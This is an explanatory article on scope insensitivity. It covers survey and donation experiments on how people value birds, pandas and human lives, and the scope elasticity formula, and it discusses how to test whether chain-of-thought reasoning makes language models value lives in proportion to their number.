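# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning makes language models multiply values by quantity

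## What would it mean for a model to multiply value by quantity?

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is valuing a larger quantity of a good little or no more than a smaller one. At the opposite extreme is linear valuation, in which the total value of a good equals the number of units times a constant value per unit, so twice as many lives count twice as much. Economists know scope insensitivity from surveys that ask people to put a price on rivers, forests or wild animals. Carson (1997) reported in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that critics' central charge against such surveys is that respondents will not pay more for more of the good. Psychologists know scope insensitivity from how people react to deaths. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to large language models and asked whether a model's answers change when it reasons in writing first.

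### The oil-pond survey

The standard example concerns migrating waterfowl that died when they landed in open ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. In May and June 1991, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, described to shoppers at two Georgia malls a hypothetical federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the netting, an amount economists call willingness to pay.

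Each shopper received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random. In one version the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, in another 20,000, and in the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size, was $25 in every group.

These averages come from 855 of the 1,205 completed questionnaires. The researchers excluded answers with no number, zeros written in protest against the question, and a few dozen very large sums. A loss of 29 per cent is considerable, but Desvousges and colleagues got the same result with other exclusion rules. Individual answers varied a great deal within each group (standard deviations run from $132 to $187), and neither of two tests that compare whole distributions showed a reliable difference between any two groups.

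Exxon paid for the study. Its tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the company expected a dispute with the federal and state governments over the monetary value of the harm to people who did not use the coast. Surveys of this kind were the main way to estimate that value, so a finding that their results do not reflect quantity was useful to Exxon. The 2010 edition of the monograph gives two accounts of how the team chose its topics. Kevin Boyle, a team member, writes in the foreword that the group chose them without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges, the lead author, recalls in his preface that Exxon sent its economists a list of research ideas and that the team responded to several of them. He adds that he had expected the survey to pass the test and was surprised by the result.

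The sponsor's interest is a reason to look closely at the design. Each version gave the number of deaths and also the share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". The team included the shares because people in earlier focus groups had tended to work them out for themselves, but a respondent who judged by the share saw a small fraction in every version. Each respondent also saw only one number. Boyle concedes in the foreword that this is a harder test than people face in a shop, where they can compare the alternatives before they choose. The flat line appears only across groups, and nobody in the survey compared 2,000 birds with 200,000 and called them equal.

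The survey varied only the number of birds, so it does not show whether people would have answered differently after more thought. Later experiments on deliberation tested this.

### The exponent that measures sensitivity

A simple formula covers the whole range from complete insensitivity to linear valuation:

V(N) = N^α

Here N is the number of units saved, and V(N) is the value of saving all of them as a multiple of the value of saving one. The constant exponent α is the scope elasticity, the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln V = α ln N, so plotting V against N with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line with slope α.

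| Scope elasticity | Value of 1 life | Value of 10 lives | Value of 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The valuation is linear when α = 1 and completely insensitive to the number of lives when α = 0, so that a thousand lives are valued the same as one. A person with α = 0.5, the middle row, always values more lives above fewer, and each doubling of the number adds 41 per cent to the value. But a thousand lives are valued at less than 32 times a single life, so each of the thousand counts for about 3 per cent of what one life counts for alone. Psychologists use the term psychophysical numbing for this fall in the value of each life as the number at risk grows. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2023) describes caring people who make great efforts for a single victim but grow indifferent to victims who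 are "one of many".

To find the elasticity between two observations, divide the logarithm of the ratio of values by the logarithm of the ratio of quantities. For the smallest and largest numbers in the bird survey:

α = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

At that elasticity, a thousandfold increase in the number of birds would raise the price by about 15 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations and group sizes gives a 95 per cent range of about −0.05 to 0.10. That range includes zero and is far below 1. The elasticity calculated from the medians is exactly zero.

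Some economists instead measure each change as a percentage of the average of the two values being compared. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) defines elasticity between two points this way. On the bird data, this formula gives about 0.05. The result differs from the logarithmic one because no increase can exceed 200 per cent of such an average, so a hundredfold rise in quantity looks smaller than it is. The logarithmic formula recovers the power function's exponent exactly and suits experiments in which quantities range from one to millions.

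An elasticity below 1 is not always an error. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 a year to a household, then under linear valuation saving 200,000 is worth $8,000 a year, which few households could pay for pond covers. Dugstad and colleagues cite a proof that, under the usual assumptions about consumers, the scope elasticity of willingness to pay lies between 0 and 1 and may be very small. In their own study of renewable energy expansion in Norway, they estimated elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58 and judged them plausible. So people are sometimes more responsive to quantity than the Georgia shoppers were, and economists do not require an elasticity of 1 to accept a valuation as reasonable.

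The argument for linear valuation is stronger when the good is human life and the question is what an outcome is worth, rather than what a household can afford. Someone who holds that every life matters equally has a reason to count the thousandth life as much as the first. A language model has no household budget, but it may well be answering as an adviser to people who do. The wording of a question therefore affects how to interpret an elasticity of 0.5, which is easier to defend in an answer about what a family should donate than in one about how much worse one disaster is than another.

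### Ways of making a model reason

A direct answer is an answer with no written reasoning before it. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing the prompt alone could make a model write a chain of thought. Each prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one. The model gave only an answer when the solved problems contained just questions and answers, but it wrote out its own working when they also included the working.

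In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it responded directly. When it wrote out its working, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a standard set of math word problems.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the procedure improved accuracy. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as without reasoning. Accuracy also did not improve when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning. The gain therefore depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer. On the easiest problems, which take a single operation, the gain was very small or negative.

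That last result bears on valuation, though the experiment varied only the reasoning and collected no valuations. Multiplying a number of lives by a constant takes a single operation, so a model that values a thousand lives at little more than one can probably do the arithmetic. If reasoning changes its answer, it is more likely because the written steps lead the model to treat the question as one that calls for multiplication.

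Written reasoning can be obtained through prompting, training, or a setting called thinking mode. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the text the model receives but not its weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Training a model to reason at length before answering does change its weights, and developers usually do this with reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs with good results). Thinking mode turns on or increases such reasoning without changing the weights.

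Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. If a reasoning-trained model shows a higher scope elasticity than an older model without such training, the reasoning may be the cause. But the two models may also differ in size, in the text they learned from, and in what their developers taught them about charity or ethics, and any of these could change how they value lives. Switching thinking mode on and off within a single model removes those differences because the weights stay the same. However, it can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the model keeps the weights from that training even with thinking off, and its direct answers may already reflect it. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning also holds the weights fixed, but the prompt can hint at how to answer. For example, telling the model to "compare the numbers carefully" encourages it to pay attention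 to quantity as well as to write out steps.

### Three claims about reasoning and number

People discussing whether models "care about numbers" tend to conflate three claims: that a model prefers more lives to fewer, that the value it assigns rises faster with the number of lives after reasoning, and that this value becomes linear in the number of lives.

Preferring more is the weakest of them. Suppose a model is offered two programmes at the same cost, one that saves 2,000 birds and one that saves 200,000. If it picks the larger programme every time, its elasticity is above zero, but it could be 1 or the 0.02 of the Georgia shoppers. Telling these cases apart takes tests that set quantity against something else.

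The claim that valuation rises faster after reasoning is about a change in slope. Suppose a model's elasticity is 0.1 when it answers directly and 0.3 after a chain of thought. The value it gives a thousand lives then rises from about 2 times the value of one life to about 8 times, which is a real effect but still far below the factor of 1,000 that multiplication would give. Reasoning could also change the level of the model's valuations without changing the slope. If it doubled every price, so that $80 became $160 and $88 became $176, the elasticity would remain 0.02. An experiment that compares reasoned with direct answers at a single quantity can detect only the change in level.

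Linear valuation is the most demanding claim because it requires an elasticity of 1 across the whole range of numbers tested. A model's valuations might rise in proportion from one life to ten but level off between a thousand and a million. The elasticity might also exceed 1. At an elasticity of 1.2, a thousand lives are worth about 4,000 times as much as one life. Reasoning that raised a model's elasticity from 1 to 1.2 would therefore make it more sensitive to number but less linear.

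If α_direct stands for a model's scope elasticity when it answers at once, and α_reasoned for its elasticity when it reasons first, the claims are:

- α_reasoned > 0, for a model that prefers more to fewer after it has reasoned;
- α_reasoned > α_direct, for a model whose valuation rises faster with number after reasoning;
- α_reasoned = 1, for a model whose reasoned valuation is linear.

A model could meet the last condition but fail the middle one if its direct answers were already linear and reasoning didn't change them. To estimate both elasticities, an experimenter has to ask about at least two quantities, each with and without written reasoning. Few studies do this. Most vary only the quantity or only the reasoning, so their results answer only part of the question. The full question is whether reasoning that comes from a prompt, training or a setting raises the elasticity with which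 a model values lives, animals and other goods, and whether it raises that elasticity to 1.

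## Does deliberation make people value lives in proportion to their number?

A theory about people gives one reason to expect that reasoning will raise a model's scope elasticity. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast process based on feeling and a slower one based on deliberate calculation. On this account, people's feelings respond to whether someone needs help but hardly to how many people do. Someone judging by feeling would therefore value eight lives about as much as one, and stopping to calculate would bring them closer to valuing eight lives eight times as much.

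### Pandas as photographs and as dots

The best-known test of this theory is in Hsee and Rottenstreich's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004). In one study, people said how much they would donate to save either one endangered panda or four, shown as photographs or as plain dots. People who saw photographs offered similar amounts for one panda and for four. People who saw dots offered significantly more for four, as Li, Liu and Li (2019) note in *Frozen by stress*.

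Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that when people rely on feeling, value is nearly a step function. It is zero when there is nothing to save, jumps when there is one panda, and barely changes after that, so the scope elasticity from one panda upward is close to 0. When people rely on calculation, their sensitivity to quantity is more constant. Hsee and Rottenstreich thus claimed that calculation raises the elasticity, but not that it raises it to 1, which would mean offering four times as much for four pandas as for one.

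The photographs and dots changed how people thought only indirectly, by changing what they looked at. Hsee and Rottenstreich also developed a more direct method called a priming task, a short exercise meant to put people in a certain frame of mind before they decide. In the calculation version, people solve arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moves in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. In the feeling version, they give one word for what they feel on hearing a word like "baby". Neither exercise involves charity, so any effect on a later donation should come from the frame of mind.

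*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* proposes that feelings respond poorly to quantity because they rank things without measuring how much they differ. A person may feel that four pandas matter more than one but have no feeling that corresponds to "four times". However, Chang and Pham's *Affective Boundaries of Scope Insensitivity* (2018) found across seven experiments that relying on feeling makes people insensitive to quantity mainly in decisions that are psychologically close to them. For more distant decisions, feeling and calculation should differ less.

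### Calculation and the single child

The experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) complicate the idea that calculation is a simple improvement that only makes people more responsive to number. They concern the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only by statistics.

People at a university in Pennsylvania received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter inviting them to donate any part of the money to the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced hunger. The other listed statistics: more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi, three million hungry people in Zambia, four million displaced Angolans and more than 11 million Ethiopians in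 need of food.

In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson about the effect. It contrasted the $700,000 the public sent for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas, with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who die in car accidents. In Study 4, 165 other people did the calculation or the feeling exercise before reading the letter.

| Before the letter | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
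|---|---|---|
| No lesson (Study 1) | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson on the effect (Study 1) | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Feeling exercise (Study 4) | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| Calculation exercise (Study 4) | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia by more than half and left gifts to the millions in need almost unchanged. The calculation exercise produced the same pattern. In both studies, people became more consistent by giving less to the girl.

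Small and colleagues recognized that telling people they react "more strongly" to individuals could sound like a hint that they give too much to them. In Study 2, they changed the lesson for half of 99 people to say that people react "less strongly" to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, and the wording made no reliable difference. This rules out the wording as an explanation for the earlier fall in gifts, but Study 2 had no group without a lesson, so it could not show that fall again.

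Study 4 has a similar gap, since everyone did one exercise or the other. The difference between $2.34 and $1.19 could mean that calculation lowered the gift to Rokia, that the feeling exercise raised it, or both. People who did no exercise gave her $2.83 in Study 1 and $2.38 in Study 3. Those amounts are closer to the feeling group's, which suggests that calculation accounts for most of the difference, though this compares people from different samples. The test value reported for the drop in gifts to Rokia in Study 4 also appears to be a misprint, because it is too small for the significance level beside it, while the effect size fits that level.

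In Study 1 the lesson did not reliably change how upset, sympathetic or touched people reported being. But these feelings were more closely related to donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups. Small and colleagues infer that deliberation makes people rely less on sympathy when they decide. The statistics had evoked little sympathy, so deliberation had little to remove there, and it did not supply another motive for giving.

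These results do not contradict the panda study, because Hsee and Rottenstreich changed the number of animals within the same type of display, while Small and colleagues changed the whole description along with the number. If we treat the two letters as a comparison between one person and roughly 21 million, the scope elasticity of the gifts in Study 4 was about −0.03 after the feeling exercise and about 0.01 after the calculation exercise. A negative elasticity means that the larger number received less. Calculation therefore raised the elasticity to around zero.

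The elasticity could not have risen much further because nobody could give more than $5. Even if everyone in the calculation group had given the full amount to the millions, it would have been below 0.09. An experiment with such a low ceiling can show whether people stop favouring the one person, but not whether they value lives in proportion to their number.

### How the value of a life falls as the number grows

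*Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) compares four curves for the value of saving lives, two of which model how people ought to value them. In the first, value rises linearly with the number of lives. The second is also linear at first, but bends upward near the point where further deaths would wipe out a whole people or species, so the last lives count for more. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not always a mistake.

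The other two curves describe what people do. The first comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and respond less and less to each further unit. This diminishing response is called psychophysical numbing, and Slovic compares it to how a whisper that is audible in a quiet room can't be heard in a noisy one. The second curve rises and then falls, so beyond some number people value saving a larger group less than a smaller one. Slovic and others call this compassion fade, or compassion collapse. A power function with a single exponent can describe the first curve but not the second, because the second curve's slope changes sign.

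The classic evidence for numbing comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 1997). As Slovic recounts, they asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. The implied value of each life therefore fell from $1,111 to $100.

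People in that study did take the numbers into account. For the group of 290,000, they would have asked for 9,000 lives saved if they had looked only at the number saved, and 174,000 if they had looked only at the share, since 9,000 is 60% of the smaller group of 15,000. The median answer was in between, which suggests that people used the share and then partly corrected for the size of the group. In another part of the research, support for sending aid to refugee camps in Rwanda fell as the camps' population grew, although the aid would save 4,500 people in every case. These experiments varied the population at risk but not how much people deliberated.

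Evidence for compassion fade comes from comparisons between much smaller numbers of people in need. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students photographs and descriptions of children in need. In a study with hypothetical money, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to two. When 168 other students could donate from 70 kronor they had earned, they gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two, a difference that was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

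In a further study by Västfjäll and colleagues, 107 students each saw one, two and eight children in separate blocks. Average gifts were 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The limit of 70 kronor does not explain why gifts fell, since students had enough to give two children twice the average gift for one, about 50 kronor. The researchers also recorded activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling, as a sign of positive feeling. It was highest for one child and much lower for two or eight.

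In another of their studies, the effect depended strongly on presentation. Students offered 31.8 kronor to a single child, 25.9 to two unrelated children and 20.0 to eight. When the same children appeared in one photograph as a family, the offers were 32.9 for two and 32.1 for eight. Grouping the children removed the compassion fade but left complete scope insensitivity, since students offered eight children about as much as one child, not close to eight times as much.

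Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine a train leaking toxic gas and to choose between two plans. Plan A had equal chances of 60 or 40 deaths, an average of 50. Plan B had equal chances of 150 deaths or none, an average of 75. Someone who valued lives linearly would choose A, but about half of the students chose B, and many said they liked the possibility of no deaths. When B's better outcome was instead the death of one named engineer, which raised the average only to 75.5, only 34 per cent chose B. With three named engineers, 40 per cent did. So for many of these students, a single named victim affected the choice more than a difference of 25 expected deaths.

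Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, tested a far wider range. They asked 25 people to imagine being a British minister who funds flood protection, with up to £100,000 available for each of 12 projects. Participants allotted an average of £13,175 to a project that would save one life in Britain. The average was about £14,900 for five lives (£2,972 per life) and about £76,000 for 10,812 lives (about £7 per life). At the top of the range, the cap forced the value per life down. But five times £13,175 is under £66,000, so most participants could have multiplied for five lives and did not.

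Scope elasticities calculated from these averages show how far the results are from linear valuation:

| Task | Numbers compared | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gifts, unrelated children (Västfjäll and colleagues) | 1 and 8 | −0.22 |
| Real gifts, separate blocks (Västfjäll and colleagues) | 1 and 8 | −0.08 |
| Hypothetical gifts, children as a family (Västfjäll and colleagues) | 1 and 8 | 0.00 |
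| Flood budget, lives in Britain (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler) | 1 and 32 | 0.16 |
| Flood budget, lives in Britain (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler) | 1 and 10,812 | 0.19 |

Unlike in the donation studies, the money in the minister's task was public, the victims were anonymous, and the same people judged every project. Any of these differences may explain why the elasticities in the minister's task are positive. None of the experiments in the table varied how much people were asked to deliberate.

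### Seeing the options together

In separate evaluation, a person judges one option alone, as the shoppers in the bird survey did. In joint evaluation, the person sees the options side by side. *When Is More Better?* (Hsee, Rottenstreich and Xiao, 2005) lists separate evaluation as one of three causes of insensitivity to magnitude, along with reliance on feeling and quantities that are hard to judge on their own. Few people know whether 20,000 birds is a large number to save, but in joint evaluation anyone can see that it is more than 2,000.

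Kogut and Ritov compared separate and joint evaluation in *The Singularity Effect of Identified Victims* (2005). As Small and colleagues describe it, people who could help only the one option they were shown gave more to a single identified child than to a group of identified children. People who saw both options gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything, and their average donation was lower. Seeing both removed the preference for the single child, but it didn't make people favor the group in proportion to its size.

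Small and colleagues found something similar in their Study 3, with 159 people. Average gifts were $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for Rokia with the statistics added. Donors who saw both descriptions could give only to Rokia, not to the millions, so this was only a partial form of joint evaluation. The statistics may have led donors to see Rokia as a tiny share of the people in need, rather than to add up the lives at stake.

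A more successful method is to have people value one unit first. *Unit Asking* describes fundraisers and hypothetical scenarios in which donors stated how much they would give to help one needy person, and then decided how much to give for the whole group. Asking about one person first greatly increased gifts to the group. The proposed explanation is that donors initially ignore the size of the group, then try to be consistent with their answer for one person. Of the methods tried on people, this is the closest to prompting a multiplication, because donors state a value for one person and are left to multiply it by the number of people. But the result doesn't show that they would have thought of multiplying unprompted, because the first question gave them an answer to be consistent with.

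Even when people consider two quantities together, their valuations may be far from proportional. Li and colleagues asked 248 people for the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. The averages were $51.80 and $58.53, an elasticity of 0.18. The elasticity was 0.29 among people who reported little chronic stress and 0.06 among those who reported a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that stressed people may rely more on feeling or have less attention to spare, but they measured stress rather than inducing it, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. A buyer can also reasonably value a second set of five CDs less than the first, a justification that doesn't apply to lives.

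Joint evaluation can also mislead people, because they often compare options when choosing but then live with only one, so they can mispredict how it will feel (Hsee and Zhang, 2004, *Distinction Bias*). Someone comparing two televisions may pay for a difference in picture that they would never notice at home. This objection is weaker when the options are numbers of lives saved, because the value of saving a second person does not depend on whether the donor would notice the difference.

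### Replications and null results

Early experiments found large effects. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes a study of hypothetical donations in which people were willing to give over 75 per cent more when a sick child was identified by name, age and picture. It also describes a study of real donations, in which the increase was 60 per cent. Later work found much smaller effects.

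*The Identifiable Victim Effect*, a meta-analysis of the available experiments by Lee and Feeley (2016), found that the average advantage of a single identified victim was a Cohen's d of about 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. In Study 1 of Small and colleagues, the gap between gifts for Rokia and gifts in response to statistics, before any lesson, corresponds to a d of nearly 0.9. With gifts as spread out as they were in that study, a d of 0.10 would be a difference of about 20 cents.

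Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated Studies 1 and 3 with a much larger sample and with hypothetical donations instead of the dollar bills that people in the original had just earned. They found no identifiable victim effect, so there was no effect for the lesson or the added statistics to reduce. The use of hypothetical money does not obviously explain the null result, since other researchers had found the effect with hypothetical money. Neither repeated study used the calculation exercise, so the evidence that this exercise lowers gifts to an identified child still comes mainly from the 165 people in Study 4.

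Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, used better-matched materials to compare responses to one victim and to many. They point out that Rokia's letter told a story about a child, with a picture and an explanation of how the money would help. The statistical letter listed separate facts about a group that included adults, with neither a picture nor such an explanation. Any of these differences could have changed how much people gave, even if the number of victims had no effect.

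In Hart and colleagues' first study, 924 Americans read an appeal about one single mother, five single mothers, millions of single mothers, or one together with the statistics. In the second, 1,085 people read about one person or many, and the researchers varied the images separately from the text. Neither study found a significant difference between the individual and the group in feelings, willingness to give or support for policies. These results count against compassion fade as a general rule, but they aren't evidence of proportional valuation, because if people offer the same for one mother as for millions, the elasticity is 0.

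The type of decision may matter too. Hart had earlier found that people supported climate policies more after reading about many polar bears than after reading about one, but their willingness to change their own habits did not differ. People may pay more attention to the size of a problem when asked about public policy than when asked for a personal donation.

### A rise in slope and a fall in level

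Reasoning can also increase concern. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* tested a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child should also help distant people in severe need. Reading the argument raised donations by about as much as a photograph of a single needy child. Small and colleagues expected that deliberation could raise generosity where sympathy starts out weak, for example towards people in other countries. But the pond argument gives no reason to help more when more people are in need, and the experiment did not vary that number.

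The human studies therefore support a narrower expectation than the two-process account suggests. The panda study supports the idea that calculation can make people more sensitive to quantity, and unit asking shows that a well-chosen intermediate question can raise what they give to a group. In the Rokia experiments, calculation narrowed the gap between gifts to one person and gifts to many by reducing gifts to the one person, and later studies cast doubt on how large that gap usually is. None of these experiments found an elasticity near 1, but several limited how much people could give, which would have hidden it.

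If a model gave less to a single child after reasoning, as the people in Study 4 did, its elasticity would rise even if it valued the millions no more than before. An experiment on models therefore has to record the amounts given at each quantity as well as the slope between them.

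## How can a test tell multiplying from merely preferring more?

Suppose a model chooses to save five lives rather than one. If it values lives linearly, five lives are worth 5 and one life is worth 1. If it values N lives at the natural logarithm of N, five lives are worth about 1.6 and one life is worth 0. It picks five under either function, and it would pick the larger number in any other pair, such as 1,000 lives against 999, because both functions rise with N. The same is true of N^α for any α above zero.

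Even a complete set of choices between pairs would show only how a model ranks different numbers of lives, not how much more it values one than another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that such preferences determine a utility function (a number for how much a chooser wants each outcome) only "up to monotonic transformations". This means that any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the order fits the choices equally well. To measure the distances, a test has to relate the number of lives to something else, such as a rating scale, money, another good or a probability.

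### Ratings, gifts and prices

With a rating scale, respondents report directly how far apart they place the options. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When each sum appeared on its own, the ratings of the nine models with training beyond basic text prediction followed power curves with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The largest sum is 60 times the smallest. An exponent of 0.37 reduces that ratio to about 4.5, and an exponent of 0.01 reduces it to 1.04.

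These exponents come from varying the amount of money and are very low, but rating scales usually have a maximum. On a scale from 1 to 10, a respondent who rates £0.20 as 1 would have to rate £12 as 60 to stay in proportion. The question was also about feelings, and someone can believe without contradiction that 60 deaths are 60 times as bad as one, yet not feel 60 times as upset. The same experiment included choices between a sure amount and a gamble over the same sums, and these choices have no such ceiling.

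A donation is easier to interpret because money has a natural zero and no fixed maximum, unless the experimenter sets one, as in the Rokia letters. The scope elasticity can be calculated from two gifts and two quantities. The harder problem is that the quantity may not be the number of people the gift will help. A donor who reads about three million hungry people is not being told that $5 will feed them all. If $5 buys the same meals whether the charity serves a village or a country, a donor who values every life equally has no reason to give more to the country. Gifts that stay the same as the quantity grows are evidence of scope insensitivity only if the question specifies how many people the gift will save.

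Researchers can ask about willingness to pay directly, as the bird survey did, or infer it from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers it from 240 choices between two alternatives under a budget. It fits a random utility model, which estimates the value of options from how often a respondent chooses each one over others. In the usual version, each feature of an alternative has a weight, as does its price. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of a pound or dollar gives the most the respondent would pay for that feature.

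If the researcher's formula includes the number of lives as a single term, weight times N, the inferred prices will be proportional to N whatever the language model chose. To test whether prices rise in proportion to the number of lives, the researcher has to estimate a separate weight for each number, or estimate an exponent on N along with the weights.

### Forced choices between goods, and between lives

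A forced choice makes a model pick one of two options, with no way to decline. If both options contain the same good, the choice shows only which quantity the model prefers. Choices between different goods yield an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that the model treats as equal to one unit of the other. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving one person and saving 50 pandas, and also between saving 100 people and saving 5,000 pandas. The constant rate of 50 to one is not enough to show that the model values people and pandas linearly. The rate would also be constant if the value of N people were a ln N + b and the value of N pandas were a ln N + c, with the same a, or if both values were power functions with equal exponents. A constant rate shows that the two values rise in the same way, but both could be almost flat.

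In other forced-choice tests, a model must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save more, and its response to number can depend heavily on how the scenario is presented. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed and measured sensitivity to number as the slope of the model's probability of acting. Models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini had positive slopes when the scenarios were written, but the slopes often fell close to zero when the scenarios were shown as images.

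A positive slope means that the model acts more often when the trade is better, which is compatible with any exponent above zero. The design also groups scenarios by ratio, so saving two people while losing one counts the same as saving four while losing two. If a model values lives linearly, the net gain is one life in the first case, two in the second, and 200 when 400 are saved and 200 lost. If it values them logarithmically, the gain is ln 2 in all three. Grouping by ratio therefore discards the comparison that could distinguish linear from logarithmic valuation.

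### A gamble over lives

Probabilities can supply the missing distances. Suppose one programme will save 100 people for certain, and another has a probability of one half of saving 300 and otherwise saves nobody. If the value of N lives is N^α, the gamble has the higher expected value when

½ × 300^α > 100^α

Dividing both sides by 100^α and multiplying by 2 gives 3^α > 2, so the gamble wins only if

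α > ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63

Two valuers who both prefer saving 300 lives to saving 100 can still choose differently between saving 100 for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300. A linear valuer takes the gamble because its expected 150 lives exceed 100. A valuer with α = 0.5, who values n lives at n^0.5, takes the certain 100 because its value is 10, while the gamble's expected value is about 8.7.

The choice in one gamble shows whether the exponent is above or below 0.63, and a series of gambles narrows it down. In every row of the table, the certain option saves 100 lives and the gamble has a one-half probability of success. Only the number saved if the gamble succeeds changes.

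| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | The gamble wins if α is above |
|---|---|
| 190 | 1.08 |
| 210 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 |

A model that declines at 190 and accepts at 210 has an exponent between 0.93 and 1.08, which is close to linear, but a model that accepts at 300 could still be far from linear.

This assumes that the chooser maximizes expected value and has no further dislike of risk. Suppose it values lives linearly but is cautious, and treats a total value of V as V^0.5 when outcomes are uncertain. It will decline the gamble at 300 exactly as a valuer with α = 0.5 would. A minister who refuses to stake 100 certain rescues on a coin toss for 300 may well think that 300 lives are worth three times as much as 100. In general, the choices let us infer only the product of the exponent for value and the exponent for caution.

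Asking the same question about deaths can help separate the two explanations. Suppose 100 people will die for certain under one plan, while another plan has a one-half chance of killing 300 people and otherwise kills nobody. Caution still favours the certain option, but diminishing value favours the gamble, because deaths beyond the first hundred add comparatively little to the perceived harm.

| Valuer | 100 saved for certain, or a half chance of 300 | 100 dead for certain, or a half chance of 300 |
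|---|---|---|
| Linear, neutral about risk | Gamble | Certain option |
| Linear, cautious | Certain option | Certain option |
| α = 0.5, neutral about risk | Certain option | Gamble |

This works only if respondents judge outcomes relative to the number in the question, as prospect theory supposes. People can also gamble because they are drawn to a possible outcome with no deaths, as the Oregon students who considered the toxic train may have done.

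### From paired choices to a logarithmic curve

Mazeika and colleagues inferred the shape of models' valuations from forced choices, without using gambles over lives. Other researchers have adapted their method.

The method starts with a list of outcomes written as short sentences. In the study of quantities, each outcome is in effect "N units of X", where X might be the lives of people in a country, an animal species, or the wellbeing of a named person. The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and tells it to answer only "A" or "B". Because the model answers directly, the method varies quantity but not reasoning.

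The model answers each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, because models often favour one letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was option A. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as a sign of indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split.

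The main experiments used a list of 500 outcomes, which has 124,750 possible pairs. Asking about every pair would take a lot of compute, so the researchers asked about 8,965. An algorithm chose many of these as it went along, favouring pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

The next step fits a random utility model of a type named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

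P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The fitting procedure adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

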